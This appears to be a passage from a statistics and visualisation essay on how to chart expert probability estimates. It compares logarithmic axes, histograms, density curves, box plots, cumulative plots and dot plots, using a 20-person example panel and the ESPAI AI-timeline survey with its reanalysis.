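The 720,000 expected deaths still matter, and a cheap precaution might be worth buying at 0.01% but not at 0.001%. Both are possible arguments for a logarithmic axis, but the decision to buy depends on which side of a threshold each expert's estimate falls. A line drawn at the threshold shows this on any axis, as long as the answers near it can be told apart.

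A linear axis alone is inadequate for answers like the example panel's, because it squeezes half of them into 2 millimetres. A log-odds axis shows more clearly how people disagree, but a linear axis is better for showing how much the disagreement affects expected losses. Printing both takes little extra effort. A trough that appears on both wasn't created by the choice between them, and the analyst should mention in the text any trough that appears on only one.

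### How people read logarithmic scales

All of this depends on readers being able to use a logarithmic axis, and many can't. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis. In one question, students had to choose the value of a point that, on the logarithmic version, lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. The correct option was 300, but someone reading the axis as linear would choose 500. Only 42% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 86% of the linear group. Computer science students did no better than language students.

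This mistake also applies to probabilities, because it involves reading the position of a single point rather than judging growth. On a log-probability axis, the point halfway between 1% and 10% is about 3%, which is also the example panel's median. A reader who takes the axis for a linear one would read it as 5.5%. The point halfway between 10% and 100% is about 32%, but the same reader would read it as 55% and wrongly conclude that an expert who gave that estimate thinks catastrophe more likely than not.

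Specialists also make mistakes with logarithmic axes. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 623 completed answers. They randomly assigned people to graphs with two linear axes or two logarithmic axes. On their overall measure, 93% of those shown linear graphs interpreted them correctly, compared with 56% of those shown logarithmic graphs. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

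Menge's account of the project, *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, adds that people's confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A referee contributed to the rejection of an early version of the paper after misreading its axes, which ran from 1 to 100 metres, as running from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres. The survey's questions differ considerably from the task of reading a chart of expert opinion. One asked which of two animal populations changed more steeply with distance, but a reader of a respondent chart doesn't have to judge slopes. The survey also didn't test graphs with only one logarithmic axis.

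The largest of the COVID-19 experiments has the same limitation. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's cumulative death toll on a linear or a logarithmic axis and asked in which of two periods in spring 2020 deaths had risen more. They report in a summary for a general audience, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, that 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. For a similar question about an invented infection, their regression implies about 92% and 10%. Guessing would have produced more than 10% correct answers, so most of the logarithmic group had probably taken equal heights on the axis to mean equal numbers of deaths.

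A commenter on the summary objected that the questions all tested whether people could judge a change over about a week, which is easy on a linear chart. The logarithmic chart also had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers conceded that other questions or a better-labelled chart might have produced different results. The Vilnius experiment supports the objection. When students had to predict which of two countries' paths a third would follow, 96% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 60% of the linear group. Similarly, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) asked people to pick the odd one out from a set of growth charts, and found that each scale had a slight advantage depending on how curved the data were. But the logarithmic axis helps people make predictions because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, and that advantage doesn't apply to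 a chart of expert opinions, which doesn't show growth.

Romano and colleagues also concluded that the scale changed how worried people were and which policies they supported, but this part of the study is much weaker. Without control variables, none of those differences was significant at the usual 5% level. They became significant after the analysis controlled for factors including whether each person had understood the chart, which the scale itself had affected. Romano and colleagues also cite a Canadian study that found no effect of scale on respondents.

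*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested ways of showing people their chance of dying if infected. In one experiment, people saw a 12% risk marked on a vertical scale that was either linear or logarithmic. The mark was higher on the logarithmic scale, and the researchers expected the risk to seem greater there. When people rated the risk from 0 to 100, they gave it 40.5 on the logarithmic scale and 38.9 on the linear one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of how well they understood the scale and how far they trusted it didn't differ significantly either, although the difference in trust is described as significant in the paper's discussion. People also saw the risk as a number, so they may have had little need to read it from the scale.

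The researchers had planned to show other participants a risk of 0.1%, where a logarithmic axis would be more useful, but an error in the graphic made those answers unusable. A separate experiment with 700 people tested a display even closer to a chart of respondents. All of them saw a 2% risk on a logarithmic scale, and one group also saw how the UK population was distributed along it. This group rated the chart harder to understand than the others did. We can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the axis, because there was no linear version for comparison.

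A logarithmic scale can be easier to read when its labels show how the values multiply. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested grids that place risks by likelihood and impact. Each of the five likelihood levels was roughly five times the one before, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Some of the 1,273 participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone read that each level meant a fivefold increase. Even so, the average score for comparing risks was 7.6 out of 18 with the plain numbers and 10.4 with the multiplying ones. By the same reasoning, a chart of expert opinion should label its axis 0.1%, 1% and 10% rather than use the logarithms −3, −2 and −1.

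Readers may find it hard to compare ratios on a logarithmic axis, even though equal ratios take up equal lengths on it. In *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), people estimated ratios less accurately with a logarithmic scale than with two of the alternatives. One of these, EplusM, gives each power of ten the same length but spaces the values evenly within it, so 5.5% lies halfway between 1% and 10%. *Beyond Log Scales* (2025) argues that this spacing is closer to how people think about large numbers. Its 112 participants preferred EplusM bar charts to logarithmic ones, found them less demanding, and were about as accurate with both.

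EplusM would suit a chart that people use to look up single values, but it is a poor choice for showing whether experts form camps, because it can make evenly spread answers look clustered. The answers in the evenly spread panel double from 0.125% up to 64%, so they are equally far apart on a log-probability axis. On an EplusM axis, the step from 0.5% to 1% is five times as long as the step from 1% to 2%, and the answers bunch up just above 1% and again just above 10%.

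## Histograms, density curves and box plots

A histogram can also make evenly spread answers look clustered, whichever axis it uses. It divides the axis into ranges called bins and draws a bar over each bin to show how many answers fall in that range. The histogram's shape depends on how wide the bins are and where they begin.

With linear bins ten percentage points wide, the bars for the example panel have heights of 11, 2, 3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The chart looks like one cluster with a long tail. With bins one power of ten wide, starting at 0.001%, the heights are 1, 2, 5, 2 and 9, plus a separate bar for the single answer of 0%. This chart has two peaks.

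### Bin edges and bin widths

Both histograms count an answer that falls exactly on a bin edge in the bin above it. Ten of the panel's 19 nonzero answers fall exactly on an edge of the logarithmic bins, because people often answer in round numbers and chart designers often use round numbers as bin edges. The statistics program R counts such answers in the bin below by default, which produces a different chart from the same answers.

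| Logarithmic bins | Bar heights, without the 0% answer | Trough between the main peaks |
|---|---|---|
| One power of ten, edge answers go up | 1, 2, 5, 2, 9 | 1% to 10% |
| One power of ten, edge answers go down | 3, 4, 2, 3, 7 | 0.1% to 1% |
| One power of ten, edges moved by half a power | 1, 2, 4, 2, 7, 3 | 0.32% to 3.2% |
| Two powers of ten, edge answers go up | 3, 7, 9 | None |
| Half a power of ten, edge answers go up | 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 1, 1, 1, 6, 3 | 0.32% to 10% |

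The two main peaks appear with every choice of bins except the widest, but the position of the trough depends much more on where the edges fall. An analyst who wrote that "few experts put the risk between 1% and 10%" would be relying partly on the software's rule for answers that fall exactly on an edge. Placing the edges at values no expert gave, such as 0.32% and 3.2%, avoids that problem.

In *Histogram lies about distribution shape*, Silveira and Siqueira (2021) plot 29 numbers arranged symmetrically around 6. With bins 1.5 units wide, the tallest bar stands to one side of the centre. Starting the bins one unit later produces the mirror image. They also plotted 800 invented heart rates with different numbers of bins. Six bins made the distribution look almost flat, seven made it lopsided, eight removed the lopsidedness, and nine put a break in the middle.

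Narrow bins cause a different problem, leaving gaps between rounded answers. On a logarithmic axis, the popular answers 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% lie 0.3 to 0.4 of a power of ten apart. If people use only these values and their equivalents at other powers of ten, a histogram with ten bins per power of ten will have seven of every ten bins empty. The gaps in the table's last row, just below 0.01% and 0.1%, have the same cause.

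Bins a third of a power of ten wide can even create false camps. Suppose six answers, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, each get ten responses. Bins starting at 1% then have heights of 20, 0, 10, 20, 0 and 10, because 1% and 2% share a bin and the next bin, from about 2.2% to 4.6%, contains none of the six answers. Placing the edges between the answers, at about 1.4%, 3.2%, 7.1% and so on, gives six bars of equal height.

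Bins of unequal width need care. A designer might sort the example panel into "under 1%", "1% to under 10%" and "10% or more", and draw three bars of equal width. Their heights would be 9, 2 and 9, which looks like an evenly split panel. On a linear axis, however, the third bin is 90 times as wide as the first. If each bar's area showed the number of people, the heights would be 9, 0.22 and 0.1 people per percentage point, and the second camp would almost vanish. The chart with equal bars is reasonable, but it has roughly the effect of a logarithmic axis without being labeled as one.

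Software usually chooses the number of bins by a formula. Sturges' rule, a common default, takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, rounds up and adds one, which gives six bins for the example panel. The rule assumes that the answers come from a single bell curve, which makes it awkward for a chart meant to show whether there are two camps. Li, Munk and colleagues (2016), in *The Essential Histogram*, instead work out which distributions are statistically consistent with the data and draw the histogram with the fewest bins among them. This guards against peaks caused by chance, but with only 20 answers many distributions fit, so the result would probably have very few bars.

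### Density curves

A density curve has no bin edges. It replaces each answer with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together, a method known as kernel density estimation. For n answers x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at x is

f(x) = 1/(n × h) × sum over all answers of K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here K is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. Dividing by n × h makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The curve is high where several bumps overlap and low where there are few answers nearby.

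The bandwidth matters much as bin width does. With bell-shaped bumps on a log-probability axis, the example panel's 19 nonzero answers produce these curves:

| Bandwidth, powers of ten | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Four clear peaks, near 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 20% |
| 0.5 | Two peaks, with a trough about a third lower than the smaller one |
| 0.75 | Two peaks, with a trough about 3% lower than the smaller one |
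| 1 | One peak, near 11% |

At the narrowest bandwidth, the curve has four peaks, the first of which represents a single person. At the widest, the sceptics appear as the tail of a worried majority. Readers can't tell from a curve how much it was smoothed, so the caption should state the bandwidth.

The bandwidth of 0.75 comes from Silverman's rule, the default in many programs. The rule multiplies 0.9 by the smaller of two measures of spread (the standard deviation, and the interquartile range divided by 1.34), then divides the result by the fifth root of the number of answers. It works well for a single bell curve. But when a panel splits into camps, the distance between them increases the spread, so the rule smooths more and flattens the trough between the camps. For this panel, it leaves a dip so shallow that few readers would notice. The Sheather-Jones method adapts better to other shapes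 and usually gives a narrower bandwidth for such data.

Bumps also spread past the ends of the probability scale. On a linear axis, Silverman's rule gives the example panel a bandwidth of about 7.3 percentage points, and about 27% of the area under the curve then lies below 0%. On the log-probability axis with a bandwidth of 0.75, about 11% lies above 100%. Cutting the curve off at 0% hides the impossible values but leaves the curve too low just inside the boundary, where half the panel's answers are. Boundary reflection is better because it folds the part outside the boundary back inside. A log-odds axis has no ends for the curve to spread past, but answers of 0% still need separate treatment.

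*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a density curve fits its data. For each answer, the software calculates the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of that answer. If the curve fits, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The example panel's linear curve does badly on this check because even the lowest answer has about 27% of the area to its left, so no share can be smaller than that. In the paper's own example, where values were limited to a fixed range, the check rejected a density curve that ignored the limits.

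They also tested a sample from a bell curve after replacing about a fifth of its values with exactly 1. The density curve turned this spike into a low, rounded bump and failed the check, even with the Sheather-Jones bandwidth. A histogram also failed, but a quantile dotplot (a chart of dots at evenly spaced quantiles) passed. They suggest treating any repeated value that makes up more than 2% of the sample as a warning sign. In the example panel, 20% of the estimates are exactly 0.1%, and most surveys of probabilities will have similar spikes at round numbers.

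### Violin and ridgeline plots

A violin plot is a density curve drawn next to its mirror image, usually with a narrow box plot inside. The mirror image adds no information. A ridgeline plot stacks several density curves vertically, often overlapping. Both plots make it easy to compare groups, such as the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but they have all the problems of density curves.

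When density curves compare groups, the groups can share a bandwidth or each have their own. The R package ggridges by default chooses one bandwidth from all the data together. In the institute's study, the sceptics' starting answers covered more than seven powers of ten, while the concerned group's covered little more than one. A shared bandwidth wide enough for the sceptics could easily smooth away any division within the concerned group.

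Giving every violin the same area can also mislead, because a group of nine people then looks as large as one of 900. Printing the number of respondents beside each violin helps, and so does drawing a short line for every answer. The bean plot, a variation from 2008, draws these lines automatically.

### Box plots

A box plot reduces the answers to a few quantiles. The box runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile, with a line at the median. Lines called whiskers extend to the furthest answers within one and a half box lengths of the box, and answers beyond them appear as separate points, called outliers.

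The example panel's box runs from 0.1% to 20%, with the median line at 3%. That line is the most prominent mark on the chart, but it falls in the gap between the two camps. Readers may think the box shows the panel's central body of opinion.

A single-peaked panel can have the same box plot as the example panel. For example, 20 people might answer 0, 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 2, 4, 5, 8, 12, 20, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 90%. On a linear axis, the box, median line, whiskers and outliers all match. But in bins one power of ten wide, the nonzero answers form bars of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 people, with no trough.

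The outliers depend on the axis too. On the linear axis, the upper whisker can't extend past 49.85%, so the chart marks the two people at 50% and the one at 90% as outliers. If the software calculates the whiskers from logarithms instead, it marks none of the nonzero answers as outliers. It would be a mistake to call 50% an outlying view based on the first chart.

Montalcini and Rousseeuw (2026), in *The bixplot*, offer a repair. Their chart looks for clusters and gives each one its own box and density curve, with a short line for every individual answer. It works in several steps:

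1. If there are fewer than 30 answers, the software draws them all as one cluster.
2. For a larger sample, it runs the dip test, and again draws one cluster unless the p-value is below 0.01.
3. If the test rejects a single peak, the software tries different numbers of clusters, starting from two and allowing at most one for every 15 answers and never more than seven. Each cluster must occupy its own stretch of the axis and contain at least three different values. Within those limits, the software keeps answers as close as possible to the median of their cluster.
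4. It keeps the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. For each answer, this score compares a, the average distance to the others in its cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so it is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart.

On a dataset of penguins, the bixplot split the bill lengths of birds on one island into two clusters, which the violin plot showed less clearly. With its default settings, the bixplot would still draw the example panel as a single box with its median in the gap, because 20 answers are too few to split. The lines for individual answers would at least let a reader see the gap. Users can lower the minimum, but the dip test would still have little power with so few answers.

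The rule about different values is a more serious problem for surveys, where people round. Two clusters need at least six different values between them. Suppose a survey of 200 experts gets 100 answers of 0.1% or 0.2% and 100 answers of 20% or 30%. The experts are clearly divided, but their answers contain only four different values, so the default settings can't split them. Rounding can also lead to a false split, because the dip test can treat ties as peaks. The method uses distances, so it may find different clusters on linear and logarithmic axes. Montalcini and Rousseeuw describe the bixplot as an exploratory tool, and say that finding three clusters doesn't confirm that the population has three groups.

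### Tests of default settings

Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2019), in *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions*, compared charts drawn with default settings. They combined 15,500 points from each of two bell curves of equal width and moved the centres apart. The trough between the peaks is shallow at first, and when the centres are 2.4 standard deviations apart it is only about 9% lower than the peaks.

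Two peaks became visible at a distance of 2.4 in the ridgeline and bean plots, and at 2.5 in the histogram. The dip test was consistently significant from about the same distance. The violin plot from R's vioplot package didn't show two peaks at any distance plotted, although violin plots from two other packages did.

The defaults also created features that weren't in the data. For 1,000 random points from a flat distribution, the histogram, ridgeline plot and bean plot all suggested several peaks, while the dip test found no evidence against a single peak (p = 0.44). In financial data from 269 companies, the bean and ridgeline plots put about a third or more of some curves below zero, even for quantities where at most 1% of the values were negative. In another dataset, a violin plot showed density across a gap in the data.

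Silveira and Siqueira are less concerned about default density curves. They drew one set of students' heights with 35 combinations of bump shape and bandwidth rule, and the overall shape hardly changed. But heights in a fairly uniform group tend to form a single smooth peak, which is easy to draw well with these rules. The results from Thrun and colleagues are a better guide to data with two peaks or a hard limit, and expert probabilities can have both.

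Thrun and colleagues judged the charts themselves, without testing other viewers, and they were promoting their own alternative, the mirrored density plot. It did best in their comparison, though they acknowledge that its smoothing method may show too many peaks. Their smallest dataset had 269 cases, far more than many expert panels. With fewer than 50 answers, their plot by default shows the individual points instead of a density curve, which seems a sensible rule for small surveys.

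### What viewers notice

In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether viewers could spot flaws in charted data. They recruited 32 people online and excluded two who got every practice question wrong. In each of 81 trials, a participant saw 20 small charts of the same type, each showing 50 data points. Nineteen showed random samples from a bell curve, and one had a flaw affecting 10, 15 or 20 points. Participants knew what kind of flaw to look for and had to pick the chart that contained it. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

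The three kinds of flaw resemble features of expert surveys. To make a gap, the researchers removed the points from a range near the middle, leaving something like the trough between camps. A spike was a group of identical values, as when many experts give the same round answer. The "outliers" formed a clump at one end, which in a survey could be a minority camp.

| Percentage correct | Density curve | Histogram | Dot plot |
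|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 56.8 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Gaps | 43.5 | 25.5 | 46.8 |
| Outliers | 64.3 | 39.8 | 41.7 |

Participants were best at spotting spikes, with 58.8% correct across all the charts, compared with 48.6% for outliers and 38.6% for gaps. Histograms were significantly worse than the other charts for showing gaps, and density curves were significantly better for showing outliers. Even when told to look for a gap, participants missed it more than half the time on every type of chart.

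The number of bins and the bandwidth also affected what people saw. With seven bins, the number from Sturges' rule, people found gaps in histograms only 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 14 bins they found them 36% of the time. A wide bin combines the empty range with neighbouring values, so the gap becomes a slightly shorter bar that could easily be due to chance. In density curves, narrow bandwidths helped people see spikes and gaps, while wide ones helped them see a clump at one end. No single bandwidth is therefore best for showing both a trough and a distant minority.

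Sahann, Möller and Schmidt, in *Histogram binning revisited with a focus on human perception*, concluded that most formulas give more bins than viewers need. Their participants had to recognize which of four general shapes, one with two peaks, a histogram came from. More bins reduced errors only up to a point. *Color-Name Aware Optimization to Enhance the Perception of Transparent Overlapped Charts* (2024) gives that point as around 20 bins. Recognizing a general shape is a different task from finding a gap, so this result need not conflict with the previous one. For divided experts, the trough between camps matters most, which favours more bins if there are enough answers to fill them. With only 20 experts, 20 bins would mostly show gaps between individuals.

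Correll and colleagues warn that their task differs from ordinary chart reading. Participants could compare the flawed chart with 19 normal ones and knew that one was flawed, whereas the reader of a survey report sees one chart and gets no warning. On the other hand, the participants weren't experts and had no knowledge of the subject that might have helped them. The dot plots also used translucent dots that overlapped along a single line, so a popular answer appeared as a darker dot rather than a taller stack. The dot plot scores therefore don't show how well people would read a chart that stacks one dot for each respondent.

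## Cumulative plots

A cumulative plot shows every answer without bins or smoothing. The curve's height at x, F(x), is the share of respondents who answered x or less. The curve steps up at each answer by the share of respondents who gave it, so on a panel of 20 each person adds five percentage points. The dip test uses this same curve.

The reverse version starts at 100% and steps down. Its height is the share of respondents who answered x or more. For the example panel, the two curves have these heights:

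| Probability x | Answered x or less | Answered x or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 80% |
| 1% | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 100% | 5% |

Each row adds up to more than 100% because people who answered exactly x count in both columns. This can matter a lot when people give round answers. In the example panel, 45% of people answered 10% or more, but only 35% answered more than 10%, so the axis label has to indicate which share the curve shows.

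The example panel's curve is flat at 50% between answers of 1% and 5%, where nobody answered. On a log-probability axis, the two camps appear as two climbs with a gentler stretch between them. The curve reaches 40% at an answer of 0.1%, gains 15 points before 10%, and gains the remaining 45 points from 10% upward. On a linear axis, the curve rises to 50% almost at the left edge, and its longest flat stretch lies between answers of 50% and 90%, with one person beyond it. Changing the axis moves the steps sideways but doesn't change their heights, so both charts show the same share of experts at 10% or more.

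Answers of 0% don't need a floor value. If a logarithmic axis starts just below 0.001%, the example panel's curve begins at 5%, the share of the panel (one person) who answered 0%. But the starting height also includes any nonzero answers below the start of the axis. If the axis started just below 0.1%, the curve would begin at 20%, and readers would need a label to know that a quarter of those people had answered exactly 0%.

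The main drawback is that troughs are hard to see. The example panel and the single-peaked panel with the same box plot have cumulative curves that never differ by more than two people, or ten percentage points. A reader would have to compare slopes to notice that only one of the panels has a thin middle.

Cumulative plots work well for comparing groups that barely overlap, because several lines can share one chart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned participants, the curve for the sceptics' initial answers would reach 100% of the group at an estimate of 3%, and the concerned group's curve would stay at 0% until an estimate of 4%. As with violin plots, the chart also needs to show the size of each group.

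### Curves of probability against year

The cumulative curves that appear most often in discussions of AI timelines plot one person's probability that some kind of AI will exist by a given year against the year. A height of 50% on such a curve means that the person thinks arrival by that year is as likely as not, whereas on a cumulative plot of respondents it means that half the people gave that answer or a lower one. The ESPAI asks for both kinds of answer, with single probabilities for outcomes such as extinction and three points on a curve for timelines.

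To combine many people's timeline curves, analysts often take their mean. If Gᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives for arrival by year t, and there are n respondents, the averaged curve is

G(t) = (1/n) × sum over all respondents of Gᵢ(t)

This is the linear opinion pool. Its height is the probability of arrival for someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's beliefs.

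Suppose ten people are certain that the technology will arrive by 2030, and ten others are certain that it won't arrive before 2100. From 2030 until 2100, ten curves are at 100% and ten are at 0%, so the average stays at 50%, although nobody on the panel gives that probability for any of those years.

Reports often quote the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, but on this panel that year depends on a single person. Adding one member to the early camp would raise the flat stretch to 52% and put the year at 2030, while adding one to the late camp would lower it to 48% and put the year some time after 2100.

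A vertical slice through the individual curves at 2050 shows two camps, with ten people at 0% and ten at 100%. A cumulative plot of those 20 probabilities is also flat at 50%, but here the flat line means that nobody gave an answer between 0% and 100%.

### The ESPAI timeline charts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI and plots averaged curves for two questions, one about automating every task and one about automating every occupation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The averaged curve for tasks reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The curve for occupations reached 50% in 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022.

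For each round, the charts show the averaged curve, a band for its 95% confidence interval, and thin lines for a random subset of individual forecasts. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 band. Grace and colleagues explain in the caption that it is narrower because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

The warning is needed because a confidence interval around an average is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. The interval estimates how far the average might have moved if the survey had reached other researchers, and its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many participants as the one before, which alone would make the interval about half as wide. The interval can reveal little about individual answers. If 2,000 people answered in the same proportions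 as the 20 in the example panel, the 95% interval for their mean would run from about 14.3% to 16.4%, and none of them would have given an answer within it.

Only the thin lines show disagreement between people, but a reader can't count dozens of crossing lines or see whether they form groups. A random subset of lines can also miss a minority altogether. A distinctive view held by 5% of respondents would be absent from a random sample of 30 lines about a fifth of the time.

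The lines also combine answers to two forms of the question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17.

Adamczewski found a similar gap for retail salespeople. Among people asked when the chance of automation would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the probability of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so only about half gave at least that figure. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the gap comes from the question rather than a difference between the groups. It still widens the spread of lines on a chart that combines answers to both forms.

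### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, published in December 2024, changed each step between the raw answers and the chart. The first step is to fit a full curve to each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. One respondent put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by several hundred.

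Adamczewski replaced the earlier fits with curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the earlier fits were acceptable. However, he judged more than 15% of them extremely poor. This matters more for the thin lines than for the average, because each line is meant to show one person's forecast and a poor fit may badly misrepresent it. The formula for his curves is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

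Adamczewski next merged the questions about tasks and occupations, resampling the occupation answers so that both questions had equal weight. He argued that the two ask about nearly the same thing, and that publishing them separately lets readers pick whichever result they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the result for tasks, one gave both results, and the rest gave neither. Merging the questions removes that choice, but it also makes differences caused by the wording look like disagreement between experts. He acknowledged that some people would call expert opinion here unstable rather than divided.

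The third change was to take the median of the curves instead of their mean. This table gives the years in which the combined curves reach three probabilities, according to his analysis.

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of new curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

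His midpoint for occupations under the earlier method is six years earlier than the published midpoint of 2116. He chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. Taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, which isn't true of the mean.

In every case he plotted, the median curve was lower than the mean in the early years, higher in the later ones, and steeper overall. In the early years most people give low probabilities, and a minority with high ones pulls up the mean. Later, most people give high probabilities, and a minority with low ones pulls it down. The steeper curve suggests more confidence, but part of the steepness can come from the median moving from one camp to the other. On the two-camp panel with one extra member in the early camp, the median jumps from 0% to 100% in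 2030, hiding the fact that ten of the 21 people disagree. The mean curve at least has a flat stretch that might make a reader suspicious.

Adamczewski found something like those camps in the answers about occupations. He drew histograms of the probabilities from people's fitted curves for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the probabilities were very low, with a tail of high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there was one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and he called opinion extremely polarized. Most people were nearly certain that automation would have happened by 2500. The answers about tasks never split as strongly.

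Some of that split may come from the two forms of the question. When asked for the probability of full automation within 50 years (by 2073), about 85% of respondents gave 60% or less. Most of the curves near 100% in the 2080 histogram therefore probably came from people who were asked to give years instead. Separate histograms for the two forms would show how much of the polarization remains.

Adamczewski is most confident about his last change, which was to shade the central half of respondents' curves, from the 25% to the 75% quantile in each year, instead of the confidence interval. The range of 1% to 60% for 2048 comes from this band, which runs from 25% to 100% by 2103. He tried wider bands, but one containing 95% of the curves covered almost the whole chart, and he judged even 70% too wide to be informative.

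The shaded half is much better than a confidence interval for showing how far apart experts are, but like the box in a box plot, it can't show whether they form camps. Its edges also don't show any one person's forecast, because different people may be at the 25% quantile in different years. The band always excludes half of the respondents, the ones who disagree most. A small cumulative plot of respondents for one or two chosen years, printed beside the timeline, would show both these respondents and any camps. The code needed to produce the underlying probabilities is open source, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that anyone can use it for their own analysis.

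### How well people read cumulative curves

Experiments on cumulative curves have mostly tested outcome distributions. In the classic experiment, Ibrekk and Morgan (*Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, 1987) showed well-educated people nine displays of a single uncertain quantity, including an error bar, a pie chart, a box plot with the mean marked, several versions of a density curve, and a cumulative curve. Participants had to estimate the mean, the probability that the quantity was above a given value, and the probability that it lay between two values.

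No display was best for everything. The cumulative curve on its own severely misled some people about the mean, but it led to very good estimates of the two probabilities, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which describes the experiment in more detail. With density curves, people asked for the mean tended to choose the peak unless the mean was marked. Ibrekk and Morgan found that a "rusty" knowledge of statistics didn't improve performance, and that engineers did about as well as people without a technical background.

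The difficulty of estimating the mean from a cumulative curve matters less for a chart of expert opinion than it did in that experiment, because surveys usually report the median, which readers can find where the curve crosses 50%. A reader who mistook that point for the mean would badly underestimate the mean of the example panel, which is far higher. But the curve works well for reading off the share of experts above a threshold or between two values, which an official needs to do to find out how many experts put the risk at 10% or more.

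Later evidence on that strength is mixed. Edwards, Snyder and colleagues (2012), in *Decision Making for Risk Management*, ran two experiments on a wide set of displays, the second under time pressure. According to the food safety guidance, people estimated probabilities poorly from ordinary cumulative curves, contrary to the 1987 result, but more accurately from reverse cumulative curves than from any other display. One possible reason is that the reverse curve shows the chance of exceeding a value directly, while readers of the ordinary curve have to subtract from 100% to get it.

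The two studies may also have measured slightly different things. Ibrekk and Morgan asked people what the forecast said, but according to the guidance, it is unclear whether Edwards and colleagues asked for that or for people's own opinions. In the 2012 study, box plots and error bars worked best for a simple decision, and people rated both as more useful than cumulative curves. In a 2018 experiment cited in *Croissant Charts* (2026), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues found that cumulative plots and quantile dotplots could both improve decisions about transit.

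None of this tests whether people can spot camps of experts in a cumulative curve, and a reader who can extract a share correctly might still miss the flat stretch that separates two camps. The reverse version seems better for showing how many experts see a high risk, and the same authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* recommends pairing it with a density curve. Ibrekk and Morgan similarly advised placing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve, with the same horizontal scale and the mean marked on both. For a panel of 20, a row of individual answers could replace the density curve. Readers could then read shares from the upper chart and look for camps in the lower one.

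## Dot plots of respondents and quantile dotplots

The simplest dot plot is a row of dots, one for each respondent, placed at the answer that person gave. It needs no bins or smoothing, and readers can count the respondents. But experts often give the same round numbers, so the designer has to decide how to show dots that would overlap.

### Ways to place the dots

A strip plot puts all the dots on one line. The example panel's 20 people gave 12 different answers, so a strip plot with solid dots shows only 12 marks, and the four people who answered 0.1% look like one. Translucent dots help a little, but it is hard to tell three layers from four.

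Jitter moves each dot up or down by a random amount to separate them, but even a few dots often still overlap. If the four people at 0.1% get random heights in a band ten dots tall, at least two of their dots will overlap about 80% of the time. Moving dots sideways as well makes overlaps rarer but changes the values they show. On a 20-centimetre linear axis, a dot at 0.1% that moves 2 millimetres to the left lands at −0.9%.

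A swarm plot places each dot at its exact answer and moves it up or down just far enough to avoid touching its neighbours. The plot widens where answers are common, much like a violin plot, but the designer doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

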